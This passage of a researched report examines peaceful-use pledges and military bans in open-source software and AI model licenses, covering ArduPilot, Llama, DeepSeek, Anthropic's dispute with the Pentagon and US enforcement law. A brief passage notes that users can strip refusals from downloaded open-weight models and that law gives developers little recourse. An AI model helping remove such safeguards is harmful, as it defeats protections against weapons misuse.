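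The damage was serious, but its extent is disputed. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) gives a Ukrainian figure of up to 40 bombers destroyed and an American estimate of about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed.

Two of the project's three founders reacted within hours, with more astonishment than protest. According to ITC.ua's *The drones that destroyed the Russian planes were controlled by ArduPilot software*, Chris Anderson wrote that it was crazy that ArduPilot, which began in his basement 18 years earlier, was now destroying large parts of the Russian air force. Jason Short said he would not have predicted it "in a million years", and added, "I just wanted to make flying robots." Neither was speaking for the current developers. Short had handed over maintenance of the drone software in 2012, long before the project had a weapons rule.

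Any member of the development team who knowingly helped prepare the strike would have broken the code. The Security Service broke neither the code nor the license, because it had never joined the team and the GPL gave it the same rights as any hobbyist. Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, pointed out to Hamill that Russia could use ArduPilot too. She also said that the open-source community and its licenses make no judgment about who uses software or for what. That is true of the license, but ArduPilot's developers had made such a judgment in 2018, in a document that applied only to themselves.

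ArduPilot's developers had known about military use for some time. In an earlier forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user asked whether they knew that armed drones in the Middle East and elsewhere ran on their work. A team member called this regrettable and said the developers had voted to keep the project out of weapons. The member acknowledged that ArduPilot had been used as a weapon in numerous conflicts, and said the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such systems.

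Others in the thread didn't find military use regrettable. One praised the R18, a Ukrainian drone that runs on ArduPilot, for defending civilians, and wrote that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty. This amounts to the loose reading of "peaceful" as non-aggressive. A country under invasion has a right to defend itself, so destroying the bombers that attack it could count as a peaceful purpose. ArduPilot's ban on weaponization has no exception for self-defense. To apply one, the developers, who come from many countries, would have to decide who the aggressor is in each war.

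### Two pledges with more leverage

The license for ml5.js, a machine-learning library for artists, students and hobby programmers, requires anyone who uses the library to follow the project's code of conduct. Michael Weinberg, who worked on the license, says the team kept the two documents separate because copyright lasts for decades and no definition of bad use is likely to hold up for that long, especially when people disagree about who is a terrorist and who is a freedom fighter. The community can revise its code as circumstances change, and its members, more of them artists than lawyers, are more comfortable amending a code than a license.

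A user falls out of compliance only when a committee of community members agrees that they have violated the code. Hundreds of people may contribute to a library, and each licenses their own part to its users. Without the committee, any contributor could accuse a user based on an eccentric interpretation of the code. BigScience's license designates no such body to decide whether a violation has occurred. The committee still has to find out about a violation, and a court may not act on its decision.

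The drawback is that the community may later prohibit uses it now allows, and Weinberg concedes that this uncertainty could alienate some users. As a safeguard, each contribution reverts to the permissive MIT license after three years. As long as people keep developing the library, the current version includes newer contributions, so the code of conduct still applies to anyone who uses that version. People who object to the code of conduct can use a version more than three years old.

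Anyone releasing an open-weight model could copy this design. At the recent pace of progress, its restrictions would have stayed in force for most of a model's useful life. But unlike a library, a model usually comes out all at once, so its restrictions would all expire on the same day.

Hardware makers have an advantage because they can question buyers before handing anything over. In October 2022, six robotics companies, including the four-legged robot makers Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. Ventresca (2022) reports in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech* that the companies also promised to review carefully how customers intend to use the robots.

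The companies wrote the letter because a few people had publicized makeshift attempts to arm robots already on the market. Reviewing customers can stop a buyer who is open about such plans, but it does little to stop one who lies or buys a used robot.

The pledge is also narrower than a promise of peaceful use. The signatories stated that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that opposes autonomous weapons, objected that the pledge did not rule out working with armed forces. Boston Dynamics had marketed its robots for military inspection, rescue and logistics, and its owner, Hyundai, has a subsidiary that makes tanks. None of this contradicts the pledge, which commits the companies to unarmed robots but allows them to have military customers.

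Competitors were free not to sign, and one that didn't was Ghost Robotics, whose robots the Department of Homeland Security had chosen to patrol the border with Mexico.

One of the six signatories, Open Robotics, is in much the same position as an open-weight releaser. It is best known for the Robot Operating System, open-source software that anyone can download and build into a machine. The pledge covers software as well as robots, so Open Robotics can refuse to write code for a weapon or to help the people who build one. But a weapons maker can download the public software without buying it, so Open Robotics has no sale to refuse.

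### What a community can withhold

ArduPilot's developers apply their community code mainly by refusing to help. In another forum thread from before the strike, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user asked how the software coped with electronic warfare, such as radio jamming, and whether anyone was testing it in Ukraine. One participant warned that the question wouldn't get much of a response because of the code, but offered general advice about shielding the electronics. The user remarked that the Russians would hardly struggle with the moral dilemma. Another participant, writing for the project, replied that it takes no part in any war and won't discuss military matters.

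How much losing the forum's help hinders someone depends on how much help they need. ArduPilot's public documentation would fill about 700 printed pages, and a state can hire its own engineers. A small armed group with little expertise might need the forum more.

The developers also can't always tell what they are helping with. In the thread on military use, one participant admitted cringing at ArduPilot's support for dropping bags of flour and fruit, a popular hobbyist challenge, because the calculation is identical for a bomb. The participant had become selective about whom to help. A team member added that search-and-rescue equipment, which the project fully supports, can be close to a weaponized version.

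AI coding assistants probably make refusal less effective, because a user whom the forum turns away can ask an assistant to explain or modify the public source code. By early 2026, ArduPilot had published guidelines that prohibit AI assistants from generating code that supports weaponization and require them to refuse to prepare contributions that would violate the developer code. An assistant that reads the guidelines file may well comply, but a weapons developer can delete the file from a private copy of the source code.

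Exclusion is a harsher penalty, at least for those who contribute code. A company that can't get its changes into the official software has to maintain its own version and adapt it whenever the project publishes an update. The DIYbio drafts include no such penalty, although a community lab could presumably turn somebody away under its own rules.

ArduPilot's developers also give up the chance to build a business like Auterion if they follow their community code. Lorenz Meier, who created the rival open-source autopilot PX4, co-founded Auterion. The company sells a commercial version of PX4 and focuses mainly on weaponized drones and robotic vehicles. Armies use both autopilots, but an army that chooses ArduPilot must either do without paid help from its core developers or find one willing to break the code.

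The codes also provide a standard that other people can cite or copy. The critic of the ODIN judged the company by a five-year-old draft that nobody could enforce. The developers of the ArduPilot Methodic Configurator, a tool for setting up ArduPilot vehicles, copied the ban on weaponization into their own code of conduct and replaced ArduPilot's name with their tool's. Such a rule spreads only when developers add it deliberately, because the Contributor Covenant concerns how participants treat one another. An AI project that adopts the template unchanged has rules against harassment but none about what people do with its models.

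## The bans on military use in the Llama and DeepSeek licenses

ArduPilot's developers could ban weapons work only among themselves, because the GPL kept them from restricting users. Meta and DeepSeek wrote their own license terms, so they could restrict users directly, and both banned military use in 2023. Researchers and companies that work for China's armed forces have since built on models from both, and neither company has publicly sued anyone over it. Meta has kept its ban but exempted the United States and a list of American allies. DeepSeek dropped the ban from the licenses for its newer models.

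### What Meta's policy forbids

Llama's license includes an acceptable use policy. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for activities that risk death or injury. The first examples are "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything covered by US arms export rules. A separate item covers guns and illegal weapons. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* contained the same ban, and the Llama 4 version adds activities covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons.

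This wording is much more specific than "peaceful purposes", and "espionage" covers some of the intelligence work that ArduPilot's rule against weaponization leaves unclear. The clause is still ambiguous because it lists military use as an example of activities that risk bodily harm. A quartermaster who uses Llama to order boots could argue that the ban doesn't apply because nobody is in danger. Meta seems to read the clause more broadly, since it later announced special permission for work as harmless as summarizing aircraft maintenance documents.

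The policy gives an email address for reporting violations, but it doesn't commit Meta to doing anything about them.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they built on a Llama model. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the paper to wide attention that November.

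The researchers built ChatBIT by taking a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, adding parameters of their own, and training it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and give reliable information to people making operational decisions. Later versions were to help with strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. According to the paper, ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers didn't say how they measured this or whether the model had entered service.

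Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT could do much, because its 100,000 training records are "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) that other models learn from. But ChatBIT's builders started with a model already trained at that scale, and adapting such a model takes far less data than training a new one, so her comparison understates what 100,000 records could do. Still, there is no public evidence that ChatBIT worked well.

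It is also uncertain which terms the researchers broke. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The military ban applied if the model was Llama 2, but the first Llama's license allowed only research. Pomfret and Pang also found a clearer case, a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker that the US government links to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft.

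Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told the reporters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Nover reports in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that the company also called the alleged role of one outdated model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

Nover also writes that Meta said it took unspecified action against the developers. Pomfret and Pang report only that the company said it took measures to prevent misuse, which could refer only to its general safeguards. No lawsuit or other specific step against the researchers has become public. A July 2025 commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing Llama's military ban as a challenge.

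The clause did let Meta disown ChatBIT by pointing to a rule it had already published. But Meta responded publicly only after the researchers had described their work in a paper and journalists had read it. If a military laboratory had published nothing about its work, Meta would have had no reason to respond.

### The armies Meta exempted

In November 2024, the same month as the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies and contractors for national security work. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* names Lockheed Martin, Amazon's cloud division and Oracle among the partners. Oracle was using Llama on aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose problems faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data.

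Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended such uses as responsible and ethical. He argued that they would support American security and prosperity and help establish American open-source standards in the global AI race, according to Mobile World Live. A Meta representative said the company was also offering its models to agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States.

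In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union to the allies that may use Llama for national security. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, by Clegg's successor, Kaplan, lists 19 partner companies, including the weapons maker Anduril and the data company Palantir. Kaplan says that Llama has helped to develop tools for the US military that improve decision-making and "mission-specific capabilities", but describes only one project in any detail, a pilot with a US Army support command to speed up routine repairs.

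Kaplan also explains that armed forces like open weights because they can train Llama on secret data and run it on classified systems. The same features suited the researchers who built ChatBIT.

Meta could make these exceptions because a license is a permission from the owner, who may give somebody else a different permission. A military ban in a license therefore restricts every user but not the licensor. Suppose Heron's license forbids military use of its aerial-photograph model, and the defense ministry of Heron's own country asks for the model. Heron can sign a separate agreement with the ministry without breaking its license or having to tell anyone who chose the model because of the ban.

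To rule this out, Heron would have to make a binding promise to someone else or share ownership of the model with people who could refuse. ArduPilot has roughly this kind of shared ownership by accident, because it has many contributors, whereas Meta can decide alone.

Llama's clause leaves Meta free to choose which armies may use the model. Meta's choices follow American alliances, and Kaplan says the company will consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government". Meta now permits Italian army units to use Llama but still bans Brazilian and Indian ones. In its announcements, Meta also doesn't rule out any particular military use, such as weapons that choose their own targets. Kaplan leaves it to the countries to use AI ethically and lawfully.

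There is a reasonable case for the exemptions. The ban did not stop the ChatBIT researchers, but a company like Lockheed Martin, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, probably would have respected it. So a ban on all military use was likely to restrict the armies Meta's leaders wanted to help more than it restricted the ones they worried about.

But this argument implies that the clause has little effect, because allied armies have permission and China's military researchers have shown that they will go ahead without it. The ban might still deter contractors in other countries, but there is no evidence either way.

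Meta has not written these exemptions into its policies. Even the Llama 4 policy, published after the first exemptions, has no exception for any army. The Llama 2 policy on Meta's website still contained the ban in July 2026, as did the Llama 3 policy in August. As of late 2026, the written ban covers every army, and the exemptions, including NATO's, rest on public announcements and any agreements Meta has made with its partners.

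The Llama 4 policy also withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union. A French defense contractor might therefore need Meta to waive both this restriction and the ban on military use.

### DeepSeek's clause and its disappearance

The license that DeepSeek (2023) adopted on October 23, 2023 closely follows BigScience's OpenRAIL text. The second of its 11 restricted uses is "For military use in any way". This is broader than Meta's clause because it doesn't mention bodily harm, so it would cover using the model to run an army's payroll, manage its hospitals or supply its boots. The ban matches the strict reading of "peaceful" as non-military and has no exception for national defense.

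The flow-down clause also comes from BigScience's license, and so does the rule that models trained on the original's output count as derivatives. DeepSeek explains in the preamble that it added the restrictions so that it could enforce the license if somebody misused the model.

DeepSeek added terms to its license that make Chinese law govern it and give exclusive jurisdiction to the courts of Hangzhou, where the company is based. If DeepSeek wanted to stop a supplier of China's army from using its model, it would have to ask a Chinese court. There are also other reasons to doubt that any court would enforce such a ban.

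DeepSeek first released V3 under this license in December 2024. The next month it released R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, under the MIT license. In March 2025 it released an updated V3, called V3-0324, also under the MIT license. As a result, neither R1 nor V3-0324 has a military ban or a flow-down clause. DeepSeek was one of several developers that moved to permissive licenses.

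The change did not formally release people who had downloaded the original V3, since their copies came with the old terms. This hardly matters in practice, because anyone who found the ban inconvenient could download V3-0324, a better model with no restrictions, about three months later.

Meta's license bans use by any military, but Meta exempts the ones it chooses. DeepSeek instead gives everyone, including the PLA and the Pentagon, the same rights to its newer models, and it couldn't withdraw those rights from a particular military.

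### What China's army sought and what it fielded

In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders from PLA entities that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models. Only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The same month, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), which counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek.

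The two reviews overlap. Jamestown gave Reuters its report early, and Reuters could not verify all the tenders in it. The numbers are also small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement site posts each day, although the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear there.

A tender shows only what an army wants to buy, but Cheung and Lau found that defense companies had won contracts to build AI tools for the PLA. Private firms won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, perhaps because they adapt faster than state-owned ones. The winning companies may not have delivered anything yet.

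A 2025 patent filing from Beihang University, which is known for its military aviation research, describes using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to engage other drones and light aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that claim and warned that patents don't necessarily describe working technology.

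A few uses went beyond documents. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. The public record doesn't show whether the army bought it. A senior aircraft designer at AVIC's Shenyang institute, who had worked on two of China's carrier-based fighters, said the team was already using DeepSeek in its research. Cheung and Lau also mention pilot projects but call adoption "nascent".

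Researchers at an army artillery and air defense academy thought R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and drones. They considered V3 more suitable but weaker at reasoning, and warned that it sometimes produced risky tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Neither review documents troops using a weapon that runs on DeepSeek.

Whether these projects broke a license depends on the model version, which the reviews rarely identify. Cheung and Lau name R1 and V3 only when describing the experts' opinions of those models.

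| Documented use | How far it got | Model | Did its license ban military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Described in a paper, service use unknown | Llama 2, or possibly the first Llama | Yes, if it was Llama 2 |
| AVIC jamming strategies | Described in a paper | Llama 2 | Yes |
| Norinco P60 | Vehicle unveiled | DeepSeek, version unknown | No if it was R1, yes if it was the original V3 |
| PLA tenders | Sought, with some contracts awarded | DeepSeek, versions unknown | Unknown |
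| Beihang drone swarms | Patent filing | DeepSeek, version unknown | Unknown |
| Xi'an battlefield scenarios | Claimed in a research summary | DeepSeek, version unknown | Unknown |
| Shenyang aircraft design | In use by a research team | DeepSeek, version unknown | Unknown |

Norinco unveiled its vehicle after R1 came out but before V3-0324 did, so it either used R1, whose license allows military use, or used an older model and violated DeepSeek's license. All the other DeepSeek projects in the table came to light in 2025, when an unrestricted version was already available, so quite possibly none of them broke any license.

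DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about military use. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. Reuters did not confirm this. If it is true, DeepSeek helped its own country's military, as Meta did openly in the US, and the 2023 ban would not have prevented this because DeepSeek could always waive it.

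### The dispute over "all lawful use"

A developer that keeps its model weights private can decline to supply an army. Anthropic did so in 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control.

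Much of the history appears in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In fall 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions before it could offer Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

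Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

The department's main argument concerns who makes military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over the operations of the armed forces, which answer to elected leaders. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said Anthropic expected the department to call and ask permission in real time if it needed an exception. He also feared the company could disable or alter Claude during a war.

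Michael gave a simpler version of the complaint in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that because the department's suppliers are mostly weapons developers, a model they can't use for weapons development or battlefield management is a supply chain risk. The limits he described are broader than those in the court record, where only autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance remained in dispute.

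Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the government makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The two sides disagreed more about what the department could do to a company that refused its terms than about whether the department had to buy Claude. Even Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor. The ban on contractors went much further than that.

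Anthropic feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

But refusing also had benefits. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprinted an April court order that cites Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the app store. On November 19, Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The company could evidently withstand the consequences of refusing, but a start-up that depended on a few government contracts might not have survived a similar ban.

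The courts have split, partly because the department used two different laws. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Lin permanently blocked the first designation on August 27. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The law behind that designation also requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin found that Anthropic was not one.

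On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, whatever their motive. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates its product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, though the ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government.

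On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided as of November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed, since 2018, three major rulings that favored the government.

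Under the appeals court's reasoning, any developer that builds a peaceful-purpose pledge into its model by training it to refuse weapons work might be a supply chain risk, however good its reasons. The worry should be smaller for an open-weight model, because the army could retrain its own copy.

Anthropic had less control over the military's copies of Claude than the term "closed model" suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on defense use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model after deployment. Military users kept relying on Claude for operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

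Anthropic was similar to Meta in this respect, but it had more leverage because it knew its customer, had a contract with it, and could decline to supply the next model. An open-weight developer could get some of this leverage by selling support or custom versions, but only over customers who need them.

Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of AI. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. One of them, OpenAI, says its own defense contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". But if those terms are as firm as they sound, the department can accept limits much like Anthropic's, which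 supports Judge Lin's view that the department was punishing Anthropic for the public quarrel. The department can also run Llama on its own computers, and neither of the limits that Anthropic refused to drop appears in Meta's announcements.

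## Whether the law would enforce a pledge

Anthropic's limits on military use were terms in a contract with a customer it knew. The releaser of an open-weight model usually has only a license file and a download page. To stop an army that ignores the license, the releaser would have to convince a court that it owns the weights the army copied, or that the army agreed to the terms. Both claims are doubtful. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, reviewed the options under American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) and concluded that terms attached to open-weight models are the most likely to fail. When a releaser breaks a pledge about its own conduct, the public has to rely on different laws, which also have gaps.

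### Whether anyone owns the weights

Most software licenses rely on copyright. Copying a program without the owner's permission is generally illegal, so the owner can attach terms to that permission. A user who goes beyond the permission infringes the copyright. A stranger who never saw the terms can also infringe it, because copyright applies to everyone.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. American copyright protects the work of human authors, and the US Copyright Office has refused to register images that people produced just by typing a prompt, because the machine determined how the instruction was carried out. Training has the same problem, because developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers that no person picked. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably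 a procedure for turning an input into an output.

The best argument that copyright protects weights compares them to compiled software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. Downloading weights also copies them whole, which looks more like piracy than borrowing an idea. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote by hand, while weights have no handwritten original. That seems right for a model trained on most of the web, but less obvious for a small model whose makers selected every training example to get a particular style. No American court appears to have settled either case.

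A developer could instead claim copyright in its collection of training data. But copyright protects a collection only if its selection involved some creativity, and taking everything available online doesn't qualify. Arguing that the weights contain the training data would also help the writers and artists who are suing AI companies for copying their work. The code that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but users can load the same weights with other software.

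If Henderson and Lemley are right, nobody needs the permission that Llama's license and the OpenRAIL licenses grant. A defense contractor that found a copy of the weights could use them without infringing anything, even if the license forbids that use.

### Whether a forbidden use infringes copyright

Even if a court finds copyright in Heron's aerial-photograph model, Heron must still show that military use infringes it. Courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission, and covenants, which are separate promises by the user. Breaking a condition can be copyright infringement, but breaking a covenant supports only a contract claim.

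*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, decided by the Federal Circuit appeals court in 2008, shows how courts can enforce a free license. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source project for controlling model trains. A company copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and other notices that the license required. The trial judge considered these requirements only covenants, or contractual promises, rather than conditions on the permission to copy. The appeals court disagreed, because the license let people copy the files "provided that" they met its terms. The court also recognized that people who give software away can have an economic interest in how others treat it.

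The lesson for drafters is to write restrictions as conditions, as BigCode did in its license. But *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 decision by the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits how far this can go. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while its customers were away from their computers. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms. The court held that players who used one broke their contract but didn't infringe copyright, because the ban had no connection to an exclusive right of the copyright owner, such as copying, adapting or distributing the game. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. (MDY still lost on another claim, under a law against bypassing access controls.)

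A ban on military use closely resembles Blizzard's ban. A soldier who uses Heron's model to count tanks makes the same copies as a forester who uses it to count trees, and only the purpose differs. Heron could argue that running the model copies it into a computer's memory, and that its permission never covered copying for war. But running World of Warcraft also copies it into memory, and Blizzard's infringement claim still failed.

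Heron would have a stronger claim if its terms restricted acts that copyright covers. An army that retrains the model to recognize targets is adapting it, and an army that gives the result to a contractor is distributing it. A license that withheld permission to adapt or distribute the model for military purposes would be closer to the terms in *Jacobsen*. A flow-down clause would also be closer, since it sets conditions on distribution. Under such a clause, the hobbyist who uploaded Heron's model without its license file could be easier to sue for infringement than the army that later used it.

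### Whether the user agreed

A contract claim requires an agreement, but Heron need not own a copyright. American courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them and then did something that signaled acceptance. Henderson and Lemley consider this test easy to meet. Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, meet it on their official pages by requiring people to accept the license before downloading.

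But many people get models from somewhere other than the developer, often as copies that no longer include the license. Henderson and Lemley found a site that ran Stable Diffusion without displaying any terms. In 2024, a California court rejected Meta's attempt to apply its terms of service to Bright Data, a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. Heron could require everyone to accept its license before downloading its model, but those who download it could still share it with people who haven't accepted.

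A contract also binds only the people who made it. A defense contractor that gets Heron's model from the hobbyist has promised Heron nothing. Some courts have held later recipients to restrictions on a physical object or a piece of software, but Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work for models, because there is probably no property for the restriction to attach to. Heron could sue the hobbyist for dropping the flow-down clause, but even if Heron won, the hobbyist couldn't get the model back from the contractor.

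### When copyright law overrides a contract

State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption also covers material that copyright deliberately leaves unprotected, such as facts, because a company could otherwise use a contract to recreate the monopoly that Congress refused it. Heron therefore can't avoid preemption by conceding that its weights have no copyright.

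American appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on CD, ignored its ban on commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that the listings had no copyright but enforced the ban anyway. It reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to copyright, because copyright affects everyone and a contract affects only the people who make it. On this view, copyright law would almost never override a contract.

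The Second Circuit took the opposite approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where music fans transcribe lyrics, accused Google of displaying copied transcriptions in its search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court dismissed the claim because a promise not to copy the transcriptions protected the same thing as copyright.

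A military ban has a decent chance under either approach. Courts that take preemption seriously usually ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Heron's complaint would be that the army used the model for war, not that the army copied the model. Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on harmful uses to survive more often than bans on competing with the developer, and they think specific terms that have little to do with copying are the most likely to survive.

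The same feature weakens Heron's copyright claim. Under *MDY*, a ban on a purpose has too little to do with copying to support an infringement suit. *Genius* bars contract suits over bans that are too close to copying, but a peaceful-purpose clause still fits much better in contract law than in copyright, so in practice it binds only people who accepted it.

Even the contract claim could fail if courts follow *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). In that case, Judge William Alsup ruled that the social media company X could not use its terms to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts. Alsup objected that X imposed take-it-or-leave-it terms on hundreds of millions of people, which created a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress enacted. A license that applies to anyone who downloads a model could face the same objection. Henderson and Lemley think judges should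 allow terms that serve the public, such as bans on deceiving voters. That argument would be harder to make for a ban on lawful military work, which Congress funds.

Other laws give developers little help. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them, but a user who removes the refusals from a downloaded model already has lawful access to all of it. Henderson and Lemley also note that the Copyright Office does not regard bypassing a model's safeguards as breaking a digital lock.

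### If an army downloads Heron's model

Suppose Heron, a California company, requires everyone to accept a ban on military use before downloading its model. A US Army analyst clicks "accept" and uses the model to choose targets. A journalist finds out, and Heron's founders want to sue.

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, largely governs copyright infringement claims over the government's use. It lets a copyright owner sue the United States, but only in the Court of Federal Claims and only for money, so no judge can order the army to stop. The statute also protects contractors that infringe with the government's authorization or consent, so Heron would have to sue the government over their use as well.

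Bitmanagement, a German software company, sued the US Navy for copyright infringement after the Navy installed its 3D graphics program on hundreds of thousands of computers. In 2021 the Federal Circuit ruled that the Navy had infringed because it hadn't tracked usage as the parties had agreed. Bitmanagement was awarded about $154,000, a tiny fraction of what it had wanted. The court could work from the price of the licenses Bitmanagement sold. Heron gives its model away and would refuse to sell a military license at any price, so a court would have no such price to use. The copyright statute does provide minimum damages, though, currently $750 per work.

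A contract claim would probably go to the same court. Only officials with actual authority to make contracts can bind the US government, and an analyst who clicks a button probably lacks that authority. Heron would also struggle to prove a loss. Contract damages are meant to put Heron where it would have been if the army had kept its promise, and in that case the army would have paid nothing. Heron may have lost customers who dislike war, but it would need evidence of that.

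Heron's position changes with the user.

| User | Heron's best claim | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| American defense contractor that accepted the terms | Breach of contract | Preemption, and proving a loss |
| Contractor with the hobbyist's unlabeled copy | Copyright infringement | Weights may have no copyright, and a military ban may be too far from copying |
| Foreign army that accepted the terms | Breach of contract | Sovereign immunity, and collecting the money |

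The contractor that accepted the terms is the best defendant to sue, because section 1498 covers infringement, not breach of contract. An ordinary court could in principle order the contractor to stop using the model. But judges weigh the public interest before issuing such orders, and they tend to defer to the armed forces. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups said the Navy's sonar training harmed whales, but the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on it, largely because the Navy needed the training.

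American law generally makes foreign governments immune from suit, except in cases about their commercial activity. Accepting a software license looks commercial, since any company could do it. But Heron's complaint would be about targeting, which is something states do, so a court could treat the case as one about sovereign conduct. If Heron won anyway, it couldn't seize the foreign army's military property to collect.

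### What developers have enforced so far

Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its model terms, although some had suspended accounts. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have brought such a suit over a use restriction on an open-weight model. Stable Diffusion's developers did not sue when people used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent, although the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that did this.

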